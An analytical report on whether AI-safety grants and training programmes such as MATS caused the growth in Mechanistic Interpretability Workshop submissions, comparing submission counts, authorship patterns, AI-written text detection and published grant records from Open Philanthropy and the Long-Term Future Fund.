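# Did safety funding and training programmes cause the surge in mechanistic interpretability workshop papers?

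## The surge and the explanations offered for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. The name also covers the community that has grown around this work since 2020. That community has held its own workshop three times, as a one-day meeting attached to a large machine-learning conference. Researchers submitted 143 papers to the workshop in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026.

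Some people attribute the rise to money and training supplied by people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Others think large language models raised questions that would have attracted researchers whoever was paying. The answer matters to donors. If their money built the field, more money might expand it, but if not, they may have paid for work that universities would have done anyway.

### What the field studies, and where its name came from

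Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but nobody writes by hand the numerical weights that give the network its abilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations that those weights perform, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

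One example is their best-known finding, about how language models continue repeated patterns. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Given the tokens A, B, A, it tends to predict B, whatever A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explained how. Models of this type contain attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A head in an early layer copies into each position a trace of the token just before it, so the position of B records that A preceded it. At the second A, a head in a later layer, called the induction head, finds the position that records a preceding A and raises the probability of B as the next token. In ordinary text, the induction head helps a model that has processed "The cat sat on the mat" to continue a second "The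 cat" with "sat on the mat".

People can test an explanation like this. The trick needs two layers, because B and the second A share no information at the start, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. Elhage and colleagues did find induction heads in models with two attention layers and none in models with one. When Olsson and colleagues disabled the heads in small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. For large models they had mainly correlations, and they said so. Three years later, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) was still comparing induction heads with another proposed mechanism.

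The term "mechanistic interpretability" is older than the field's work on language models. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace it to Chris Olah and the Circuits thread, a series of articles that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020 to April 2021. The first article, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), examined an image-recognition network and showed, for instance, how a neuron that responds to cars draws on neurons that respond to wheels and windows. The phrase "mechanistic implementations of neurons" appears briefly in its author contributions note. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted a term that would distinguish this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an image classifier's output and which many researchers had begun to distrust.

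Several of the people involved then moved to Anthropic, and in December 2021 they switched from vision models to language models with the paper by Elhage and colleagues. Academic researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had already been analysing the internals of language models since about 2016, under the name "NLP interpretability", and had run their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. Researchers still disagree about how much the two communities differ beyond their names.

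### What a workshop submission measures

Machine-learning workshops are much less formal than the conferences that host them. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) describes its workshops in its 2026 call for proposals as an informal forum for emerging research questions. Most of their papers are non-archival, meaning the workshop does not publish them in formal proceedings and authors can still submit the same paper to a conference or journal. The Actionable Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2025 stated this rule explicitly to its authors.

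This means a submission takes little work. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS (the other large conference that has hosted the workshop) and papers already accepted by ICML. An author with a finished conference paper therefore had little left to do. Someone with a few weeks of results could write a short paper, a format the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) had set at four pages.

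Workshop papers take little work to produce, so counting them gives an early measure of a field. New entrants and half-finished projects appear in the count months before they reach a conference programme, if they ever do. The count is noisy for the same reason, since small changes in how much work is required or in the rules can move it a good deal. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), for example, advertised an "Expanded Scope" for the 2025 edition that took in any work furthering the understanding of models. The editions are also unevenly spaced, with almost fifteen months between the first two deadlines and less than nine between the next two.

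The figure of 801 exists only because ICML accepted the workshop, which involved some luck. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, Neu and Paquette (2026) reported that they had received 247 workshop proposals, up from about 150 a year earlier, and had room for 44. The two chairs cut a shortlist of about 70 partly on what they called their personal taste. ICML's call also warned that first or second editions stood a better chance than long-running series. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno, in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, were proposing a third edition, though they could cite more than 600 attendees at the second.

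### The two explanations as causal claims

Support from people concerned with AI safety reaches the field through three channels:

- **Grants.** Safety philanthropy comes chiefly from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which closed in January 2022, offered up to $1 million over as long as two years to academics, companies and independent researchers.
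- **Laboratory teams.** Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have employed interpretability researchers of their own, whose methods outsiders then take up.
- **Training programmes.** MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) pairs new researchers with senior mentors for several months. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a key point of entry for people from outside machine learning.

According to the funding explanation, these channels caused much of the rise, and without them the 2026 workshop would have received far fewer than 801 papers. Some of the material for this explanation comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who credit the mechanistic interpretability community with the field's new popularity and mention charities that have given out millions in grants. But they were writing in 2024 about interpretability in general, and did not set out to estimate the effect of the money.

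According to the research-question explanation, language models raised new and tractable questions that would have drawn researchers even without safety money, so the paper count would have climbed steeply anyway. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) give roughly this history in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Earlier work had asked why a network made a particular decision, but as models such as GPT-3 became able to generalise more deeply, researchers grew interested in how a network solves a whole class of problems. The review also allows for cultural causes, citing Saphra and Wiegreffe. Saphra and Wiegreffe in turn report that many researchers moved into language models in the excitement around GPT-3, so neither paper fits only one explanation.

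### What we should see if each is right

The timing of submissions is one way to test these explanations. Grants take a while to produce papers, because someone has to hire a student and the student has to do the research. If the funding explanation is right, submissions should rise perhaps one or two years after large grants and larger training cohorts, and fall off some time after the support does. If the research-question explanation is right, submissions should follow the arrival of new models and new results, and changes in grant-making should have little effect.

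This test is weaker than it looks, because three editions of a workshop make a very short series and many things in AI grew over the same two years. Some of the results that opened up new questions also came from laboratories that count as safety support. Anthropic's researchers named the induction head and helped to popularise the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break a model's internal activations into many features, few of which are active at once. A burst of papers after such a result fits both explanations, unless one can show that someone without safety funding would have reached it at about the same time.

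Authorship should be more informative. If the funding explanation is right, a large share of the papers should have a grant recipient, a laboratory employee or a MATS participant among the authors, and many of those people should be newcomers who would otherwise have done something else. If the research-question explanation is right, most authors should be students and academics on ordinary university money, many of them already working on language models. A low share of supported authors would limit how much of the surge the money could have caused directly, though support can also act indirectly, through free software, tutorials and prestige. A high share would not by itself show that the support caused the surge, because training programmes select people who already want to do this research, and some of them would have done it anyway.

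Interpretability venues that receive little safety money offer a way to test these explanations. They should have grown no faster than machine learning as a whole if the money caused most of the surge, but should have surged too if interest in the research questions caused it. BlackboxNLP is the obvious venue to check, but it is not a clean comparison because one of its founders, Yonatan Belinkov, received safety funding. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists him among the interpretability recipients in a $16.6 million set of grants that Open Philanthropy recommended across several research directions.

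Two further explanations, neither of which depends much on funding or new research questions, could account for part of the rise. One is relabelling, where research that would earlier have had another name is now called "mechanistic interpretability". If this contributed much to the rise, many of the workshop's new authors should have long records of similar work under older names, and interpretability as a whole should have grown more slowly than the workshop.

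The other possible explanation is AI assistance. Chatbots and coding agents have reduced the work of running experiments and drafting manuscripts, so the same number of people can submit more papers. This effect should appear late, as the tools improved, and should raise the number of papers per person. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, which fits this explanation, but an influx of independent beginners would produce the same pattern.

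### Counterfactuals, displacement and shared credit

All of these claims depend on what would have happened without the grant or programme. When a doctoral student wins a safety grant and writes two interpretability papers, the grant's effect is the difference between those papers and what the student would have written without it. If a university stipend would have paid for the same thesis, the grant added nothing to the number of papers, even if both papers acknowledge it.

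A separate difficulty is displacement, where growth at one venue or in one topic comes from work moved there from another. Interpretability researchers in 2025 had several places to send a short paper. Besides the Actionable Interpretability Workshop, Rott Shaham, Gandelsman and colleagues organised *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* at a computer-vision conference, and an ACL notice, *1st Workshop on the Interplay of Model Behavior and Model Internals*, advertised another workshop at a conference on language modelling. If authors who would once have chosen one of these went to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop in 2026, its count rose without any additional research. If authors moved the other way, the count understates the field's growth. Topics can displace each other too, since a programme that draws a student from another branch of safety research adds a paper to interpretability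 and removes one elsewhere.

Funding and a suitable research question can both be necessary for the same paper. A MATS participant needs a mentor and money to live on, as well as a problem that a beginner can make headway on within a few months. The percentages of the rise attributed to each cause therefore need not add up to 100.

The shares of a rise attributed to two causes can add up to more than 100%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 2026 workshop would have received 150 papers with neither the safety funding nor the new questions, 200 with the funding alone, 300 with the questions alone, and 800 with both. The rise is 650 papers. Without the funding, there would have been 500 fewer papers, or 77% of the rise. Without the questions, there would have been 600 fewer, or 92%. The shares add up to 169% because 450 of the papers needed both causes and are counted in both shares.

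The two causes' shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose either cause alone would have brought the total to 700 papers. Removing the money would then eliminate only 100 of the 650 additional papers, about 15%, and so would removing the questions, even though removing both would eliminate the entire rise.

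## Submission counts at interpretability workshops

Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop more than doubled with each new edition, from 143 to 320 to 801. The submission deadlines were 29 May 2024, 22 August 2025 and 8 May 2026. Submissions therefore doubled about every 13 months over the 450 days between the first two deadlines, and about every six months over the 259 days between the last two.

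### Three editions of a new workshop

Submissions rose a lot across the three editions, but three counts are too few to establish that the field's growth sped up. If submissions had grown at a steady rate from the first deadline to the last, the 2025 edition would have received about 427 papers. It received 320, so either growth accelerated after August 2025 or something about that edition kept the number down. It was the only one of the three at NeurIPS, and its deadline fell in late summer. The two ICML editions are more comparable because both had deadlines in May. Submissions grew 5.6-fold in the 23 months between those deadlines, doubling every nine months or slightly longer.

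A workshop's first edition is a low baseline. People were writing mechanistic interpretability papers well before 2024, and some of them will have missed the new workshop or had nothing ready for it. The ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) opened for submissions on 12 May, 17 days before its deadline. By 2026 the organisers had a mailing list and had run two editions, and they announced the call a month ahead. Some of the growth therefore came from researchers finding out that the workshop existed. I would expect that effect to be strongest between the first and second editions, but growth was faster between the second and third.

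The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop also changed its submission rules. In 2024 it allowed papers that were under review elsewhere or had been presented at other workshops, but not papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. In 2026 it invited papers that ICML had accepted. ICML accepted 6,552 papers that year and released its decisions on 30 April, eight days before the workshop's deadline. If 1% of those papers had also gone to the workshop, they would have added about 65 submissions. The 1% is an invented figure, used to illustrate how a change in the rules could noticeably affect the count.

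The "Expanded Scope" of the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop probably mattered less than its name suggests, because the 2024 call already covered most of it. The 2025 reminder to authors listed replications, critiques, open-source tools, datasets, educational materials and position pieces. The 2024 call had welcomed negative results, software, datasets, coding tutorials and position pieces.

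### More authors or more papers per author

The programme chairs of the 2026 edition later analysed the submissions to all three editions, mainly to find out how much of the text AI had written. Their figures also give some idea of who accounted for the growth.

Single-author papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 (roughly 13 papers) to 24% in 2026 (roughly 192). That increase of about 179 papers is a little over a quarter of the total rise of 658 submissions. If single-author papers had kept their 9% share as the workshop grew, there would have been about 72 of them in 2026. The workshop's general growth therefore does not explain the other 120 or so, which make up 18% of the total rise.

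A rise in single-author papers made the surge larger, but the number of papers with two or more authors still rose 4.7-fold, from about 130 to about 609.

The chairs also counted papers by people who were first author on more than one submission to the same edition. (The first author of a machine-learning paper usually did most of the work.) Such papers made up about 6% of submissions in 2024 and 19% in 2026, and one person was first author on six. Some of these papers also had a single author, so the two increases cannot be added together.

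These shares give a rough count of the different first authors. In 2026, about 152 papers (19% of submissions) came from first authors with two to six papers each, so there were between 25 and 76 of these people. Adding the 649 first authors with one paper each gives about 675 to 725. The same calculation for 2024 gives just under 140. The number of first authors therefore grew about fivefold, nearly as much as the number of papers.

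Most of the growth came from people who had not been first authors at the workshop before. Papers per first author rose from about 1.04 to between 1.1 and 1.2, which accounts for only a small part of the 5.6-fold increase. This is evidence against the idea that AI tools caused the surge by letting the same people write more.

AI tools could still have contributed much more than this, because they can also enable people who would not otherwise have written a paper to write one. Someone who could not have coded an interpretability experiment in 2024 could ask a coding agent to do it in 2026, and would be counted as a new author with one paper. A graduate of a training programme would be counted the same way, so the number of first authors does not separate the effect of AI tools from that of training programmes.

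### How much of the text AI wrote

Before reviewing began in 2026, the chairs ran automated checks on every submission for abstracts that looked heavily AI-generated and for fabricated references. A chair then read each flagged paper and rejected it only if its abstract was incomprehensible or its invented citations were egregious. The chairs rejected 59 of the 801 papers this way, without review. Removing all 59 would leave 742 submissions, still 5.2 times the 2024 figure. The 59 rejections understate the number of weak submissions, since the chairs rejected only the clearest cases and reviewers often complained about low-effort AI-generated papers among the rest.

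For the wider analysis, the chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text whose chief executive gave them free credits. They split each paper into chunks, scored each chunk with Pangram, and recorded the percentage that scored above 0.75. AI-generated writing became more common from edition to edition. Pangram flagged more text in single-author papers and papers by repeat first authors, the fastest-growing categories, than in the average submission.

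Heavily flagged papers had a much lower acceptance rate than the rest, and over 90% of the papers that the chairs chose as spotlights had fewer than a quarter of their chunks flagged. This suggests that AI assistance increased the number of submissions more than the amount of good research.

Pangram detects a style of writing, which limits what its results can show. A researcher who spent six months on an experiment and then asked a chatbot to tidy up the English could get a high score. The chairs point out that this kind of help is especially useful to people whose first language is not English. Someone who let a coding agent run every experiment but wrote the paper by hand would get a low score. The share of flagged text could therefore overstate or understate the share of papers that AI made possible. Judging how much AI tools explain the surge requires an estimate of how many papers would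 not have existed without them, and nobody has one.

Counting only accepted papers may not solve the problem, because both poster capacity and reviewing changed. The first edition accepted 93 of its 143 submissions. In 2026 the venue had room for only about 200 posters, so the chairs added a category of virtual posters to avoid rejecting papers above the quality bar for lack of space. Almost every review in 2024 read as human-written, whereas in 2026 half contained at least one passage flagged as AI-written and 17% were flagged throughout.

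The AI-written reviews also gave AI-written papers higher scores than human-written reviews did. The chairs found 24 heavily AI-generated papers with at least one review of each kind, and on these the AI-written reviews' recommendation scores were 1.38 points higher on average. The size of the gap is uncertain with only 24 papers, but it is a good reason not to assume that papers accepted in 2026 met the same standard as those accepted in 2024.

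The chairs thought that much of the growth reflected the natural expansion of AI research, of which mechanistic interpretability was a new and fast-growing part. They thought AI tools had probably also played a significant role by making manuscripts easier to produce, but said explicitly that they had not tried to separate these causes. They did not list safety funding as a cause. This is weak evidence at best against its having been one, because they were writing about AI-generated text and had no particular reason to discuss grants.

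Two years earlier, in their call for papers, the organisers of the first ICML Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop had instead credited much of the field's rapid growth to introductory materials, beginner-friendly coding tutorials and free software. These resources help people who have never held a grant or joined a programme. If the organisers were right, support for the people who wrote them could have had effects that a list of grant recipients would not show.

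### Growth across machine learning

Other machine-learning venues also grew quickly over the same two years, and most of their papers are not about interpretability. Whatever caused their growth probably caused some of the workshop's growth too.

The natural comparison is with submissions to the host conference, ICML. ICML (2024) reported accepting just over 2,600 papers at a rate of 27.5%, which implies about 9,500 submissions, and a published tally lists 9,653. ICML (2026) reported 24,661 submissions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a study of that year's reviewing, divides this total into 23,918 main-track papers and 743 position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Depending on the figures used, ICML submissions grew between 2.5-fold and 2.6-fold from 2024 to 2026.

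| Papers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, submitted | 143 | 320 | 801 |
| ICML main track, submitted | 9,653 | 12,107 | 23,918 |
| NeurIPS, submitted | – | 21,575 | 30,709 |
| BlackboxNLP, published | 36 | 33 | – |

The workshop's submissions grew 5.6-fold, about 2.2 times ICML's growth factor. If the workshop had grown only as fast as ICML, it would have received about 360 papers in 2026, about 440 fewer than it did.

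How much of the surge can be attributed to general growth in machine learning depends on the measure used. Had the workshop grown at ICML's rate, it would have gained about 215 papers, a third of the 658 it added. Measured in doublings, the share is a little over half, since the workshop's submissions doubled about two and a half times while ICML's doubled 1.3 times. I think doublings are the fairer measure, because anything that multiplies the workshop's submissions adds more papers when the general level is already higher. By either measure, general growth accounts for a substantial part of the surge but leaves a substantial part unaccounted for.

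Most of the workshop's apparent acceleration seems to have happened across the whole of machine learning. The workshop grew 1.9-fold a year between its first two editions and 3.6-fold a year between the next two, while ICML's submissions rose by 25% from 2024 to 2025 and then nearly doubled. Dividing the workshop's growth by ICML's in the corresponding year gives 1.5 and 1.8, although the dates do not line up exactly because ICML's deadline comes in January. Explaining the surge in interpretability therefore does not require an event in late 2025 that affected only interpretability.

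The factor of 2.2 is rough because it depends on choosing ICML for the comparison. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a paper on how conferences might cope with rising submissions, reports that NeurIPS received 42% more submissions in 2026 than in 2025. The workshop's growth over its last interval looks much more unusual next to that increase than next to ICML's near-doubling.

Single-author papers also became more common at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that covers the whole field, where they increased 13-fold in one year. The journal responded with annual quotas, and a paper counts less towards each author's quota when it has more co-authors. Someone who writes only single-author papers may now submit two a year, or four if they also review or edit for the journal. Because the increase also occurred at a general journal, the workshop's rise in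 single-author papers can be explained without safety funding or questions specific to interpretability.

The organisers of ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, described a similar change when they set their rules for 2027. They wrote that much of the recent rise in submissions across machine learning, especially in the last year, came from papers on which no author was qualified to review. They now allow each author only one such paper. They acknowledged that most conferences had not published data on this, so the claim is closer to a shared impression among organisers than a measurement. But it fits with the workshop's large number of new first authors, and it suggests that a large influx of newcomers was not limited to a field with its own training programmes.

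### What dividing by ICML removes

Dividing by ICML's growth is a crude way to control for causes that affected everyone, such as better AI tools and a larger supply of students. It works only if those causes affected the workshop and the conference equally, and they may not have. A short, non-archival workshop paper is much easier to produce with an AI assistant than a full conference paper, so AI tools may have increased workshop submissions more than ICML submissions. If so, some of the remaining 2.2-fold growth is also due to AI tools.

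A stricter test excludes all of the workshop's single-author papers. Its co-authored papers grew 4.7-fold, about 1.9 times as much as total ICML submissions. This test probably removes too much, because ICML's total includes single-author papers and because some of the people working alone at the workshop would have written their papers without AI.

Dividing by ICML submissions also treats the two main explanations unequally. Safety grants for interpretability could hardly have changed the total at a conference that receives 24,000 papers, but language models raised new questions across machine learning, and some of ICML's growth must come from people who went to work on them. The division therefore removes some of the growth that new research questions would explain, and almost none of the growth that funding would explain. The remaining factor of 2.2 needs a cause more specific to interpretability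 or to this workshop, but that cause isn't necessarily money. It could be safety support, a set of unusually tractable questions, older work under a new label, or papers that moved from other venues.

### BlackboxNLP and the older workshops

BlackboxNLP has covered similar ground since 2018 with a more academic following, and it has not had a comparable surge. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of NLP papers, lists 29 papers for *BlackboxNLP* in 2019, 33 in 2020, 44 in 2021, 38 in 2022, 30 in 2023, 36 in 2024 and 33 in 2025. The 2025 total, at least, includes the volume's front matter. The count stayed essentially flat over the period in which ChatGPT brought language models to the general public.

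A workshop can publish the same number of papers every year while receiving and rejecting more submissions. BlackboxNLP (2025) reported 99 submissions, of which the workshop accepted 28 as full papers and 26 as non-archival extended abstracts. It published about 43 papers in 2021, so it must have received at least that many submissions, and its submissions grew at most about 2.3-fold over the next four years. The actual growth was almost certainly smaller, since the workshop will have rejected some papers in 2021. Submissions to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop grew by nearly as much as this upper limit in the 15 months between its first two deadlines.

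This seems at first to count against the research-question explanation, which predicts a surge at BlackboxNLP too. The workshop's subject matter was close enough. In 2025 it listed mechanistic interpretability first among its topics, and its programme included papers on sparse autoencoders and a shared task on locating circuits in language models.

I would not put too much weight on the BlackboxNLP figures, because they stop in 2025, before the largest jump at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. Submissions across NLP also surged in the months that followed. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reports that ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system that the main NLP conferences share, received 17,087 submissions for May, up from 10,518 in January. Some of that difference may be seasonal, because different rounds serve different conferences. But I would be surprised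 if none of the surge reached BlackboxNLP in 2026, and that year's submission total would be a much better test than the earlier figures.

The two workshops also have different submission rules. BlackboxNLP's full papers are archival, so an author who hopes to publish the same work at ICML or NeurIPS would rather send it to a workshop that allows this. BlackboxNLP does accept non-archival extended abstracts, which made up nearly half of its accepted papers in 2025. Still, interest in interpretability could have grown a great deal among NLP researchers without a matching rise in the number of papers in BlackboxNLP's proceedings.

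The remaining possibility is that BlackboxNLP stayed flat because the newer workshop attracted papers that it would otherwise have received. This would distort the comparison by raising one count and lowering the other, but BlackboxNLP was too small to have supplied most of the surge. Even if it would otherwise have received twice as many papers in 2025, and all 99 of the missing papers went to the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop instead, they would account for only 15% of the rise from 143 to 801.

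It is harder to put an upper limit on how many papers came from the other possible sources. ICML held workshops on human interpretability from 2016 to 2020, but these ended four years before the 2024 workshop and could not have been losing authors to it. The gap does suggest that some interpretability researchers had no obvious workshop at ICML in the years before 2024, and the new one may have taken papers that had been going to workshops on related subjects. That would have raised the 2024 count as well as the later ones, so it could explain growth after 2024 only if displacement increased between editions, for instance as authors came to see the workshop as the main place to meet others in the field.

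ICML held 30 workshops in 2024 and 44 in 2026, so an author with a short paper had more alternatives by the third edition of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. This should have drawn some submissions away, unless the workshop became much more attractive than its rivals.

Many authors did not have to choose between venues, because the workshop's rules let them send the same paper elsewhere too. One piece of research can therefore appear in several of these counts, and adding them together would overstate how much work people did. To measure displacement, someone would need to trace where each person who submitted in 2026 had sent papers in 2023 and 2024. If most had been submitting interpretability work to other venues, then much of the surge came from researchers switching venues. If most had never submitted a paper on the subject, then the field gained several hundred new authors,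 and someone would still need to find out who trained and paid them.

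## Grant records: how much money, to whom and when

Funders publish many of their grants. These records show that roughly $12 million of safety philanthropy went to interpretability between 2022 and 2025, plus an unknown part of a $40 million call for proposals in 2025. They also show that the research idea came before the grants, but this does not settle whether the grants made the field larger.

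### The 2021 request for proposals

Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment research, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 28 October as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. Open Philanthropy wanted projects in four areas: measuring risks from AI, improving the human feedback that trains models, interpretability, and making models truthful. Grants were normally limited to $1 million over two years. The organisers extended the deadline by a week to 17 January 2022.

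Olah wrote the interpretability section. He argued that testing catches only the failures that developers think to test for. Programmers find other faults in ordinary software by reading the code, but nobody can read a neural network's weights that way. He therefore asked for research that would translate the weights into algorithms people can understand, so that an auditor could find problems nobody had anticipated.

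His distant goal was to reverse-engineer one modern network completely. In the meantime, researchers could explain more of the features a network detects and the circuits that connect them. They could also look for patterns that simplify large networks, since the largest circuit anyone had explained contained about 50,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of a language model. Some neurons also respond to several unrelated things, which makes circuits much harder to read. One theory was that this happens because models store more features than they have neurons. The call identified this problem before it occupied much of the field, and researchers later took up sparse autoencoders to deal with it.

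Most of this built on existing work. Olah expected most proposals to resemble the Circuits articles, cited those articles' results throughout, and recommended their code notebooks to applicants.

### The grants that followed

The awards came in April 2022. Good Ventures names 24 recipients, six of them for interpretability: Yonatan Belinkov, David Bau, Eugene Belilovsky, Ruth Fong, Surya Ganguli and Roger Grosse. All six worked at universities, so much of the money probably went on students and postdoctoral researchers. The published total of $16.6 million covers all the research directions. If the 24 had received equal amounts, interpretability would have got about $4.2 million, but the real figure could be well above or below that. An earlier version of the list, on Open Philanthropy's website, had a total of $14.5 million and somewhat different names.

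Open Philanthropy also paid for interpretability research outside the call. It gave Bau's group at Northeastern University another $562,128 over two years and later $1,095,017 more, according to its *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024*. It gave $1 million to a Harvard group under Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal models of their users and of themselves. The Longtermism Fund gave the same Harvard group $110,000, according to Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University*.

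The table lists the grants that Open Philanthropy made individually for interpretability. Some dates and amounts come from Longterm Wiki's *Grant* and *Leap Labs* pages, which copy funders' records. A dash marks an uncertain date.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Northeastern (Bau) | $562,128 | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2023 | FAR AI | $100,000 | Longterm Wiki |
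| January 2024 | Harvard (Wattenberg, Viégas) | $1,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | Northeastern (Bau) | $1,095,017 | Open Philanthropy |
| September 2024 | Atticus Geiger's group | $737,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2025 | Stanford (Christopher Potts) | $743,500 | Longterm Wiki |
| – | Timaeus | $1,557,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| – | Leap Labs | $230,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| – | Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Open Philanthropy |
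| – | FAR AI | $50,000 | Open Philanthropy |

These grants total about $6.1 million, including general operating support for Timaeus, a research group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to interpretability.

### Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger

Two of these grants could have brought in more authors than expected for their size, because both recipients also trained newcomers. Nanda's $70,000 was for independent research on interpretability. He had already co-written *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in 2021, and he now leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Manifund's *Neel Nanda* page. He would probably have stayed in the field without the grant. If it had any effect, it more likely changed the kind of work he did, since an independent researcher has more freedom than a company's employee to write for outsiders.

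Nanda wrote for outsiders, publishing a list of 200 open problems in mechanistic interpretability that at least one newcomer planned to use. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues) records a $70,000 grant in August 2023 for Nathaniel Monson to spend six months moving into alignment research. His goals included solving one of Nanda's problems.

The organisers of the first ICML workshop credited tutorials and free software with much of the field's growth. The published description of Open Philanthropy's grant to Nanda mentions only research, but if the grant also paid for such resources, it may have led to more papers than any other grant in the table, most of them by people who received none of the money.

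Nanda has since started making grants himself, from a budget he allocates through the funding platform Manifund. His grants in the first half of 2026 include $5,400 and $15,000 for interpretability research. Even a few thousand dollars for computing could be enough for a four-page workshop paper.

The grant to Geiger's group is more clearly connected to newcomers. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* dates the award to September 2024 and lists its purposes as research, open-source course materials on mechanistic interpretability, and a mentorship programme. The grant was $737,000 over two years. The award came after the first workshop, about 11 months before the second deadline and 20 months before the third. This timing fits the funding explanation well, and so do the grant's purposes, since most of the workshop's growth came from new first authors.

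But even if the group had spent all $737,000 on six-month stipends of $40,000, it could have funded only about 18. A large effect on submissions would have to come through the course materials, which more people can use at no extra cost. Measuring that effect would require asking people who submitted papers to the workshop how they learned the subject.

### Small grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

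The Long-Term Future Fund gives much of its money to individuals. Zhang and colleagues list about 30 of its grants from May 2023 to spring 2024 whose descriptions mention interpretability or sparse autoencoders. These grants were worth roughly $1.6 million in total. The median was $40,000, which often paid for six months' work. Several recipients used the money to continue projects they had begun at MATS. WhiteBox Research received $61,460 to pilot a training programme in Manila.

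Linchuan Zhang, the payout report's main author, considered work on sparse autoencoders among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. The fund had given Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. It had also supported Hoagy Cunningham, first author on a paper in which their team used sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in language models. Anthropic published similar research around the same time.

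A senior figure in AI safety disputed Zhang's account of this work, arguing that Anthropic's paper was much more valuable than the independent one because only Anthropic's gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. If so, many of the later papers on sparse autoencoders would have appeared without the fund's grants, though perhaps not without Anthropic's money.

During the same period, the fund made it harder to win a grant for mechanistic interpretability. Its managers thought other funders and employers now supported the topic, partly because of research the fund had paid for, and they wanted to encourage other approaches to safety. They described the change as mild or moderate. Workshop submissions still surged, so the growth did not depend on this fund becoming more generous, although other sources of money may have made up the difference.

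### The 2025 request for proposals

Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* offered a much larger sum, about $40 million over five months. It covered 21 research areas, seven of them under the heading "model transparency". An equal split would have given those seven a total of about $13 million, but the call did not set aside a sum for any area.

Mechanistic interpretability probably received less than that. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, but the only one of the seven it marked was practical applications of techniques that use a model's internals. It set a high bar for another of the seven, new model architectures that are easier to understand. A third was making small models do more of their reasoning in ordinary language, which most people would not call mechanistic interpretability.

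Open Philanthropy also wrote that researchers had so far found few cases where interpretability methods outperformed methods that ignore a model's internals. It asked people who wanted to find features inside models to look beyond sparse autoencoders, because many people were already studying them.

The main grant deadline was 15 April 2025, four months before the workshop's 2025 deadline and nearly 13 months before its next one. Few grants could have produced papers in time for the 2025 workshop, but a researcher who started promptly could easily have had a paper to submit by May 2026.

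### Totals by year

Nobody seems to have published complete yearly totals for interpretability funding. The closest source is *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* (2024), which adds up Open Philanthropy's grants for all kinds of technical safety research. It classifies most grants by name alone and warns that there are errors. The first column below gives its totals, excluding grants for evaluations, which test what models can do. The second column adds up the dated grants in the previous table.

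| Year | Technical safety, without evaluations | Individual interpretability grants |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | $0.6 million, plus part of the $16.6 million |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | $0.1 million |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | $2.8 million |
| 2025 | – | $0.7 million, plus part of the $40 million |

Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety fell by more than 80% in two years, just before workshop submissions rose sharply. This is weak evidence against the funding explanation, because individual grants for interpretability rose in 2024. However, the second column, which covers those grants, is too incomplete to show a reliable trend because it omits $1.9 million of grants with uncertain dates.

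The $12 million estimate is the sum of the assumed $4.2 million from the 2021 call, the $6.1 million in individual grants, the $1.6 million from the Long-Term Future Fund and the $110,000 for Harvard. It excludes the fund's interpretability grants before May 2023. It also excludes any interpretability grants within the $529,819 that the fund later gave to 13 recipients who asked it not to report their grants.

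At $40,000 each, $12 million would pay for 300 six-month stipends over about four years. The workshop received 801 papers in 2026 alone, so these grants could have directly paid for only a minority of the papers, unless most recipients wrote several. Another $13 million from the 2025 call would pay for about 330 more stipends, which is a lot compared with the workshop's increase of 481 papers between 2025 and 2026. The unknown share of that call is probably the largest gap in the grant records.

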